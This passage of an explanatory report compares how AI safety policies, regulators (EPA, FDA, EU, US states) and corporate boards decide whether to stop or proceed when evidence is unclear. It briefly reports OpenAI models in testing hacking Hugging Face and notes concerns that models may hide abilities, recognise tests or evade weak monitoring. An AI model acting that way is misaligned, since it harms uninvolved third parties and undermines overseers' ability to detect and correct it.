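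### What other developers have promised

Other large developers have also published safety policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. The table compares the 2025 editions of these five with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Companies revise their policies often, so the comparison may not hold for later editions.

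| Policy | When the company must stop or hold back | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | In two situations that depend on competitors | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It needs adequate safeguards before deploying a "high" capability model, and also while developing a "critical" one | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
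| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It must make an acceptable safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a critical level | An internal governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | It doesn't release a "high" risk model, and stops developing a "critical" one, unless it can reduce the risk | Senior leaders |
| xAI, August 2025 | It sets maximum failure rates for some safety tests, and may shut a system down if severe harm is imminent | Staff responsible for each risk |
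| Microsoft, February 2025 | It pauses development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough | Senior executives |

Most of these duties apply only after a company finds that a model has reached a dangerous level or that the risk can't be reduced enough. If tests are late or executives can't agree on what the results mean, the company hasn't made that finding, and those duties don't yet apply. Microsoft's promise to pause, for example, takes effect only after somebody concludes that the company can't control the risk. A requirement for approval before launch is more robust because the company can't launch without it, but it doesn't cover training runs or models already in use.

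A developer can treat an unclear finding as a dangerous one. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its "high" protections for biological risks to its ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. It took the same approach to Astra's hacking ability in August 2026. Both decisions suggest that precaution is practical, at least when the company's leaders agree that it is needed.

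### How often is a finding clear?

These gaps matter more because tests do not usually give clear answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November 2026. Each time, it accepted the main conclusion but doubted some of the evidence or its presentation.

In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research since its release. People who must decide before a release don't have that kind of evidence.

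The October review dealt with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

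This review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limitations. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, recognise tests more often than it expects, or change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic also reported that it had previously missed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse, so a finding that looks clear at the time can still be based on a mistake.

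One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic crosses it if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the change, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, if training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, a doubled pace would make it 81 times more effective, because two years of progress would fit into one.

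Anthropic publicly put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in its private report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

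In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge for themselves.

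On 9 November Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model hadn't met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the assessment covers a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research. Using forecasts lets Anthropic act before slow-moving measurements confirm the change. But it hasn't disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects.

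Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic's plans at this level include ambitious security research, closer checks on its models' behaviour, and keeping records of all critical AI development so that AI can search them for threats. Anthropic must also get an outside review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted. Version 2.2 of its policy would have required security strong enough to stop states from stealing the model if AI progress accelerated dramatically. That threshold was defined differently, so it might not have applied. But if Anthropic had handled this doubt as it did with Opus 4, a factor of 1.97 would have been enough to require the stronger security.

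### Why Anthropic changed the rule, and what critics fear

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a company pausing alone would give the lead to less careful rivals and lose both influence and the ability to study the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found lists of required protections too rigid, and couldn't specify in advance which tests would establish whether a future model was dangerous.

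The first argument depends on how likely a pause is to hand the lead to somebody worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 2% if a careful developer leads without pausing, 1% if it pauses and keeps its lead, and 5% if a careless rival overtakes it. The pause then reduces the risk if the chance of being overtaken is below 25% and increases it if the chance is higher, so a fixed rule could be wrong in either direction. A six-week pause by a company with a long lead is less likely to let a rival overtake it than a two-year pause by a company that is barely ahead.

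Critics reply that Anthropic has moved the default from stopping to proceeding. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *TIME* that without clear thresholds, danger might increase gradually with no single moment that raised the alarm. In 2025, a director who wanted to continue needed evidence that a model was safe enough, whereas under the current policy a director who wants to stop usually has to persuade the people in charge. Amodei's latest essay is consistent with this, since he writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently".

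The criticism is largely right about unclear findings, though it can make the old policy sound stricter than it was. Version 2.2 called for extra protections first and a stop only if those failed, and Anthropic could rewrite it at any time. A hard rule can also bias the assessment, because staff may play down a result that would halt a valuable project. Anthropic may find it easier to stay candid about a risk when admitting it doesn't automatically stop work, but its readers then depend more on its executives' judgement.

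That judgement is hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standard safety claims that outsiders can clearly verify. With tests this poor, a strict burden of proof might stop almost every advanced model, including many safe ones, while a loose one would let nearly all of them through. Better tests would narrow the disagreement, but until they exist, a company still has to decide whether to hold a model back or proceed when the results are unclear.

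Anthropic has recently been more cautious than its policy requires in most circumstances. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic can start a voluntary pause whenever it chooses and doesn't have to pass any test before ending it.

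## What happens when a government reviewer runs out of time?

When a government reviewer misses a deadline, the outcome depends on which of two rules the law contains. Approval by silence makes proceeding the default, so a company may go ahead unless the agency objects in time. Prohibition until approval makes stopping the default, so the company must wait until the agency says yes. Most current AI rules need neither, because they don't require an official to review an advanced model before its developer trains or releases it. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed stricter rules, but their proposals don't specify what would happen if a review ran late.

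Suppose companies submit 100 new products, two of which are dangerous, and the agency has time to review only ten. Under approval by silence, the 90 unreviewed products go on sale, including 1.8 dangerous ones on average. Under prohibition until approval, those 90 products wait, though about 88 are harmless. In this example, prohibition is better if one dangerous product does more harm than delaying 49 harmless ones. A sensible agency would review the most worrying products first, which makes approval by silence safer than calculated here.

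### How US chemicals law switched rules

The United States has tried both rules on new chemicals. Before 2016, a company notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and could start production 90 days later, unless EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA made formal determinations on only about 20% of submissions, according to *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA staff may have reviewed the other 80% too, since they could read a notice, see no cause for concern and let the 90 days run out. But outsiders couldn't tell a chemical that staff thought harmless from one they hadn't had time to study.

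In 2016 Congress reversed the rule. A company may now make a new chemical only after EPA has made a finding about its risk and taken any steps needed to control it. EPA still has 90 days, which it can extend by up to 90 more. If EPA misses the deadline, it usually has to refund the company's fee, but the company has to keep waiting.

EPA has run late most of the time. It completed 1,163 of these reviews between 2017 and 2022, typically finishing fewer than 10% within 90 days. Depending on the year, 53% to 90% took 181 days or more, according to the National Law Review. These figures may understate the delays because they leave out chemicals still waiting. By early 2017, about 600 cases were open, roughly twice the usual number. EPA announced that summer that it had cleared the backlog, but reviews stayed slow. According to an industry count in Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's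 New Chemicals Review Process*, EPA had met its deadline for 28 of 399 chemicals.

The new rule was only one cause of these delays. EPA went from making formal determinations on 20% of submissions to making them on all, which meant about five times as many for the same number of chemicals. Meanwhile, its annual budget request for its chemicals programme rose only from about $56 million in 2016 to $76 million in 2022. EPA blamed a lack of staff, and GAO added that EPA had no long-term plan for recruiting and keeping them. A campaigner quoted by Chemical Processing said that EPA had only 36 scientists for the work, and that companies sometimes sent them little more than a chemical's name and a summary of one study. In a follow-up in January 2025, GAO said that managing performance systematically could help EPA speed up its reviews.

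Congress also removed EPA's choice about whether to restrict a chemical it knows too little about. EPA must now impose whatever restrictions are needed to prevent an unreasonable risk, such as limiting how much a company makes or requiring protective equipment for workers. In 2005 GAO found that EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted by then, or 11%. Since 2016 such restrictions have become routine, though their frequency has varied between administrations. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy treated unclear findings similarly.

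Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* notes that companies often agree to give EPA more time. They may do this because they expect a rushed reviewer to impose tighter restrictions. Until January 2025, EPA still let a company start making a chemical in small amounts if it had heard nothing after 30 days. EPA now has a backlog of these small-amount applications too, partly because it stopped handling them separately from full ones, and it is trying to speed them up.

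Faster approvals can lead to lawsuits. In August 2026, two campaign groups challenged EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Under the old rule, such groups often had no formal finding to challenge.

For chemicals already on the market, the default is still to allow sales. EPA has never evaluated the risks of most of the more than 86,000 chemicals on the official list. It finished nine of the first ten evaluations required under the 2016 law between two and seven months late, and the chemicals stayed on sale in the meantime. A safer new chemical can therefore be stuck in review while companies keep selling the more dangerous one it would replace. An AI law that required approval only for new models could have the same effect.

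### Why drug regulators use both rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats silence as approval for drug trials but not for drug sales. A company can start testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. However, the company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, even if the FDA misses its own target date.

The difference makes sense because a trial puts fewer people at risk. The first stage often involves 20 to 80 volunteers, whose doctors watch them closely. An ethics committee must approve the trial first, and the FDA can still stop it later, so a missed objection usually does limited damage. A drug on sale may reach millions of people before anybody notices a rare side effect. Trials also produce the evidence the FDA needs to decide whether a drug can be sold, so delaying them would delay that decision.

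Silence from the FDA used to count as approval for sales too. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA stepped in. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was inadequate. Each time she rejected the application as incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days started again. She kept rejecting it until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Some were American, because the company had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors under the loose trial rules of the time. Later in 1962 Congress required FDA approval before any sale, so a reviewer no longer had to keep rejecting an application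 to keep an unsafe drug off the market.

Deadlines can still hurry reviewers when nothing is approved without their decision. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a deadline can cause harm even if missing it has no legal effect on the drug, because agencies don't like to miss their targets.

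If AI were reviewed the way drugs are, a developer would face a light check before training a model and a strict one before releasing it. But this works only if training is as well contained as a small drug trial. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to take part.

### What a late review stops under today's AI rules

| Rule | What developers must do | What a late or missing review stops |
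|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release | Nothing automatically, though the state can seek a fine |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Nothing automatically, though the state can seek a fine |
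| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models | Nothing, unless the European Commission steps in |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Complete an assessment before sale | The sale, once the postponed duties apply |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Set up internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Nothing |

The two state laws mainly require developers to disclose information. A developer that released a model in California without the required report would break the law, but the model wouldn't have to come offline. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about five hours' rent for the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's legislature first passed a stronger version that would have banned releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm,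 but the governor negotiated a text closer to California's. Even the stronger version didn't require an official to approve a model before its release.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models also let developers release them without prior approval. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, and tell its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than either state's, but a model stays on the market until the Commission acts.

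By default, the EU's AI Act will bar companies from selling a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, until somebody has assessed whether it meets the Act's requirements. In many cases the company does this itself, so a slow government office wouldn't necessarily delay the sale. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the EU moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies can keep selling such systems without the assessment until those dates.

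The EU Act also allows approval by silence. A company that wants to test certain high-risk systems in real conditions must ask a national authority, and it may go ahead if it hears nothing within 30 days. Countries whose law doesn't recognise tacit approval can still insist on a decision. As with drug trials, the rule for testing is more lenient than the rule for sale.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest of these arrangements. President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of each model, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems found. If the outside audit is late, the committee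 has fewer findings to act on and the company can carry on. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

### Proposals for a government brake

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed mandatory outside tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency or private testers licensed and inspected by the government could run them. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks.

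A power to block a release works more like approval by silence, because officials have to use it before the release date. Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests prohibition until approval, since an airliner may not carry passengers until the regulator has certified its design. If the law required a finished test but no government decision, the developer would have to wait for a late tester but not for a late official. Legislators would have to specify which of these rules applies.

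Amodei's November proposal goes further, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either activity. Amodei also wants industry-wide limits on how fast AI capabilities advance. The limits would be set by capability, so that an agency could hold back a model whose capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the combination as close to a "license to train". That description is fair if a developer needs approval before it starts training. If the agency only has the power to block training, a developer could start while officials were still studying the risk assessment.

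On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Taken literally, this plan makes stopping the default, because a company without that proof may not go further.

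Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. A number like this could reduce arguments about whether a model has reached a limit, but somebody would still have to judge the model's safeguards. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan doesn't include a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. The education-technology writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". He is right about the plan as it stands, since each company could decide for itself that its proof was good enough.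 The plan could be stricter than Amodei's if an independent judge assessed that proof.

### Backlogs, favouritism and delay

EPA's record is a warning for anyone who wants prohibition until approval. AI models improve so quickly that a model could be outdated by the end of a 181-day review. An AI agency would have far fewer cases than EPA's roughly 200 completed reviews a year, but each might be much harder, and the agency would be competing with AI companies for staff. More money for reviewers can help. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved over the next decade.

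Amodei expects AI to produce so many promising drugs that they will "jam or overload" a regulatory system that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through. He wants faster approval for drugs and stricter checks on AI, because he thinks slow drug reviews would mostly delay benefits, whereas AI brings new dangers that develop quickly. But these aims can conflict, because a review that delays an AI model may also delay the drugs it would have designed.

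The default also affects how officials could abuse a power to block models. Under prohibition until approval, an official can punish a company by not acting on its application. US courts can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but this takes time, and they generally can't tell it what to decide. Under approval by silence, the official has to issue an objection, which the company can challenge. But an official who favors a company that ought to be stopped can let the deadline pass. Amodei wants the government to follow a clearly defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' draft in September would have let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators hadn't published a text, so it was unclear whether the model would stay off the market during the case, which could matter more than the verdict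 if the case took a year.

Opponents also fear that slower American companies would lose ground to China. In response, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, remote access to data centres and the theft of models. Those measures would have to work quickly enough to make up for any delay, and he doesn't say how long a review should take.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. If Congress and the president can't agree, American developers can keep training and releasing models without federal approval.

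## How do companies and joint ventures break a deadlock?

Companies and joint ventures usually break a deadlock by agreeing in advance on who can decide, or on a way for one side to leave. A designated decision-maker can settle an urgent dispute about an AI model within hours. Separating the owners usually takes months and doesn't make the model safer. OpenAI and Anthropic have published tie-breaking rules for some disputes, but not for disagreements among the people who approve their models.

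### The usual steps

A joint venture is a business that two or more companies own together. When two owners have half each, neither can outvote the other, so their contract often lists steps to take if they disagree, with a time limit for each. Many contracts first refer the dispute to senior executives at the parent companies, who get a few weeks to settle it. They can trade concessions on different issues, for instance by giving way on a new factory in return for a better supply deal. In the meantime, the venture normally runs on its last approved budget, and the contract puts on hold anything that needs both owners' consent.

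A casting vote settles a dispute at the meeting itself by giving the chair an extra vote in a tie. But whoever appoints the chair then wins every tie, so equal owners often refuse to give one side that power, or they take turns appointing the chair. Taking turns gives an owner whose turn is coming up a reason to stall until it starts.

Some owners instead appoint an independent director, whom neither employs, to vote when they are split. This director already knows the business and can vote at the same meeting, so work needn't stop. But the owners have to agree on the appointment while they are still on good terms, and if the director resigns or falls ill, they have no one to break a tie.

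A binding expert decision suits questions with a factual answer, such as what a machine is worth or whether a product meets its specification. It often takes several weeks, and the side that prefers the current situation benefits from the delay, so the contract should state whether the disputed activity continues in the meantime.

If nobody can settle the dispute, one owner can buy out the other. The business keeps running while they agree on a price and raise the money, but the owners put off large decisions and good staff may leave. As a last resort, the owners dissolve the business. They stop taking on new work, sell the assets, pay the debts and divide what remains. A business sold in pieces often fetches less than one sold whole, so both owners have a reason to settle earlier.

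### Naming one price

Under a shotgun clause, also called a Texas shootout, one owner names a price for half the firm, and the other must then buy or sell at that price. It works like letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a slice, because an owner who names an unfair price may have to sell too low or buy too high.

Suppose A and B each own half of a firm that would be worth 100 to A as sole owner and 140 to B. B does better by buying if the price of a half is below 70, and by selling if it is above 70. If A knows this, A names a price just under 70, and B buys. The table shows what each ends up with, counting both cash and the value of the firm.

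| Price A names | What B does | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Buys | 50 | 90 |
| 69 | Buys | 69 | 71 |
| 71 | Sells | 29 | 71 |
| 30, when B can't raise 30 | Has to sell | 70 | 30 |

If A doesn't know what the firm is worth to B, A can safely name a price of 50, because A ends up with 50 whether B buys or sells. But the clause is fair only if both owners can afford to buy. If B can't raise 30, A can name 30 and take the firm. B gets 30 for a half worth 70 to B, and the firm goes to the owner who values it less. A contract can give B several months to find the money, though that prolongs the deadlock.

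Brooks, Landeo and Spier note in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (2010) that many contracts contain these clauses, but owners rarely trigger them. In their model, the firm would be worth the same to either owner and would do better with a single owner, but only one of them knows its value. Suppose it is equally likely to be worth 100 or 200, and the uninformed owner offers to buy or sell a half for 75. If the firm is worth 200, the informed owner buys a half worth 100 for 75. If it is worth 100, the informed owner sells a half worth 50 for 75, so the uninformed owner loses 25 in both cases.

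The informed owner doesn't want to name a price either. If the firm is worth 200 and the informed owner names 50, the other might buy at that price. A plain offer to buy avoids this risk, so owners in the model prefer it. But the other owner may suspect that anyone keen to buy knows the firm is worth more, and refuse. The talks can then fail even though both would gain from a deal. Experiments by Brooks and colleagues supported the theory.

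Contracts make the problem worse when they leave open who must name the price. *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) found that this led to unequal and wasteful outcomes in theory and in experiments. Requiring the better-informed owner to go first would help, since that owner can name a fair price and would take a risk by naming an unfair one. According to *The Texas Shoot Out under Knightian Uncertainty* (Bauch and Riedel, 2022), even an unused clause can keep partners from splitting up too early, because they face uncertainty they can't put odds on.

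### When a court steps in

Owners without a deadlock clause may end up in court. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a judge can appoint a custodian, an outsider who takes over some or all of the company's management. The judge can do this when the shareholders are too divided to replace directors whose terms have ended, or when a split board threatens the business with irreparable harm and the shareholders can't end the split.

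The translation company TransPerfect met both tests. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, were its only directors. Elting owned 50% of the shares, Shawe 49% and his mother 1%. The founders fought over pay, hiring and dividends, and by 2014 they were in court. In August 2015 a judge ruled that a custodian should sell the company, even though it was profitable, and should break ties between the founders in the meantime. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2017, with one judge dissenting. Shawe bought Elting's half for $385 million in 2018, four years after the lawsuits began, and the company kept working for its customers throughout.

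Landeo and Spier propose that courts use shotgun sales to end such deadlocks. They argue that the owners of a small, closely held company often know its value better than anyone who reads its accounts. A shotgun sale of TransPerfect might have been quicker, but only if both founders could have raised the money.

Anthropic and the main OpenAI business are also Delaware corporations, so a shareholder could in principle ask for a custodian there. But the second test concerns harm to the business, and the harm from a dangerous AI model may fall mostly on other people. A custodian also normally continues the business unless the court orders otherwise, so the default would be to proceed. Delaware judges can issue temporary orders within days, but a judge would first have to assess the same evidence that had divided the board.

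### Which devices suit a dispute about danger?

A buy-out settles who owns a company but does not remove the danger. Suppose the six directors in the earlier example own equal shares, and the three who want to stop the training run trigger a shotgun clause. If they end up selling, the run continues with nobody left on the board who objects to it. If they end up buying, they can stop the run, but the other three leave with enough money to start a rival. The price reflects what the owners expect to earn, so harm to outsiders affects it only if the owners might lose money as a result.

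Dissolution can be even worse, because a model's weights are a valuable asset and whoever winds up an AI company would normally try to sell them to the highest bidder, who might be less careful with them. A company that wants dissolution to end a danger would have to agree beforehand to delete the weights or lock them away.

Casting votes, independent directors and expert decisions are more promising because they can work within hours if the company chooses the people in advance. A casting vote is fast but adds no information. If six well-informed directors split evenly because the evidence is balanced, the chair's second vote is no more likely to be right than the first. An expert might find out something the board doesn't know, such as whether a worrying test result came from a faulty test. But an expert has no special claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, because that is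 not a technical question.

Getting a quick answer from an expert also takes preparation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, which is far too slow for a board that must decide within days. To get an answer in one day, a company would need to choose an expert and a deputy beforehand, give both access to its systems, and agree on a narrow question. It would also need to settle whether the run continues while the expert works and what happens if the expert can't tell, because otherwise the decision could stall with the expert instead of the board.

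### OpenAI's panel and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The question was commercial. Microsoft had exclusive rights to some of OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI would gain from declaring it early and Microsoft would gain from disputing the declaration. If the panel had stalled, Microsoft would have benefited because its exclusive rights would have continued. However, its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended in 2030 even without a verdict.

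The arrangement lasted about six months, until the companies amended their agreement in April 2026. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The panel would then have nothing left to verify, although the announcement doesn't mention the panel. The partners avoided a possible deadlock by replacing a hard question with fixed dates. That works for payments and licences, but a board can't use a fixed date to determine whether a model is dangerous.

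OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when it decides on safety. It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.

The committee had four members in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so it could split two to two, and OpenAI has published no tie-break. The effect of a tie would depend on which power the committee was using, because the agreement with California gives it both a right to approve the company's safety decisions and the authority to order a halt. A tie would block a release if the committee had to approve it, but would let the release go ahead if a majority was needed to halt it. OpenAI has said that the committee oversees launches along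 with the full board, so the board might settle the matter, but OpenAI hasn't explained how. The contract that sets out the approval right might make this clear, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has asked the company to publish its wording.

There is no public sign that the committee has ever deadlocked. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. A bigger worry may be that a dispute never reaches the committee. In June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test that later led to the attack on Hugging Face, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Outsiders don't know whether anybody told the committee about the earlier problems. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff.

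Under OpenAI's published tie-break for resources, the nonprofit's board decides if the nonprofit and the company can't agree on which staff, models or tools the nonprofit reasonably needs. In September 2026, though, everyone on that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people would have been on both sides of the dispute.

### Who breaks a tie at Anthropic?

Anthropic's most detailed tie-break applies to shareholder votes. Since the company listed its shares in November 2026, one share owned jointly by seven founders has carried 50.1% of the general vote. Any four founders can decide how to vote it (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). If no four agree, its votes are divided in the same proportion as the ordinary shares' votes (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

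Suppose one founder abstains, the others split three to three over a board candidate, and the ordinary shares vote 60 to 40 in favour. The founders' share then splits 60 to 40 as well, and the candidate wins. A deadlock therefore lets the ordinary shareholders decide, though they otherwise have almost no power. Founders who don't want that have a reason to compromise.

But this vote doesn't decide whether to train or release a model. It elects only three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

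Anthropic's seven-seat board can tie only if a director is absent or abstains, or a seat is empty. In October 2026 one seat was empty, leaving six directors, as in the earlier example. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026). Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed its shares, so this rule may have changed. Under the old charter, the chief executive would have decided a three-to-three split over a training run, however the board had worded the motion.

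The trust could also deadlock, because it had four trustees and an empty fifth seat shortly before the listing, and Anthropic has published no tie-break for it. Risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors need the trust's approval, so a two-to-two split would block them. The board could get around that by changing the safety policy, which requires consulting the trust but not getting its consent. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, but a divided trust might not agree on that either. The trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can also overrule it.

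The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have no way to break a tie between themselves, but they could take a disagreement to the board, which can instruct both. If the board also tied, the old charter would have given the deciding vote to the chief executive, who was a party to the dispute.

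## Should a pause end unless it is renewed?

A pause that expires automatically is easier to adopt than an open-ended one, but it may end before anyone has fixed the problem that prompted it. For most AI pauses, the best compromise is probably to set a review date and restart only if the developer has met certain conditions by then. Anthropic chose something close to this in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model until at least January. The rule for ending a pause matters most on a board that can't break a tie, because it determines which side has to win over another member.

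### Four ways to end a pause

Suppose the six-member board needs four votes to pass any motion. Four members voted to pause the training run, but one has since changed sides, so the board is now split three to three over whether to restart it.

| When the pause ends | What happens if the board splits three to three |
|---|---|
| On a set date | The run restarts on that date |
| When the company meets set conditions | It depends on who judges the conditions |
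| At the next renewal date, unless the board renews it | The run restarts on the renewal date |
| When the board votes to lift it | The run stays paused |

One member's change of mind ends a pause that needs renewal, but not a pause that the board must vote to lift.

A pause with a fixed end date and one that must be renewed by vote both end if the board ties, but they create different expectations. Staff and customers plan for a restart when the board announces a four-week pause, so an extension looks like a broken promise. If the board instead announces a vote every four weeks, nobody can count on a restart or an extension.

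Someone has to judge whether the company has met the conditions for ending a pause. If an outside tester decides, a split on the board doesn't matter. If the board has to certify this by four votes, a tie keeps the run paused.

The time between renewals matters as well. Suppose four members support the pause, and each time they vote there is a 10% chance that one of them is absent or has changed their mind. A pause with monthly renewals has to survive five votes to last six months, and it has a 59% chance of doing so. With weekly renewals it has to survive 25 votes, and the chance falls to 7%.

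### How four earlier moratoria ended

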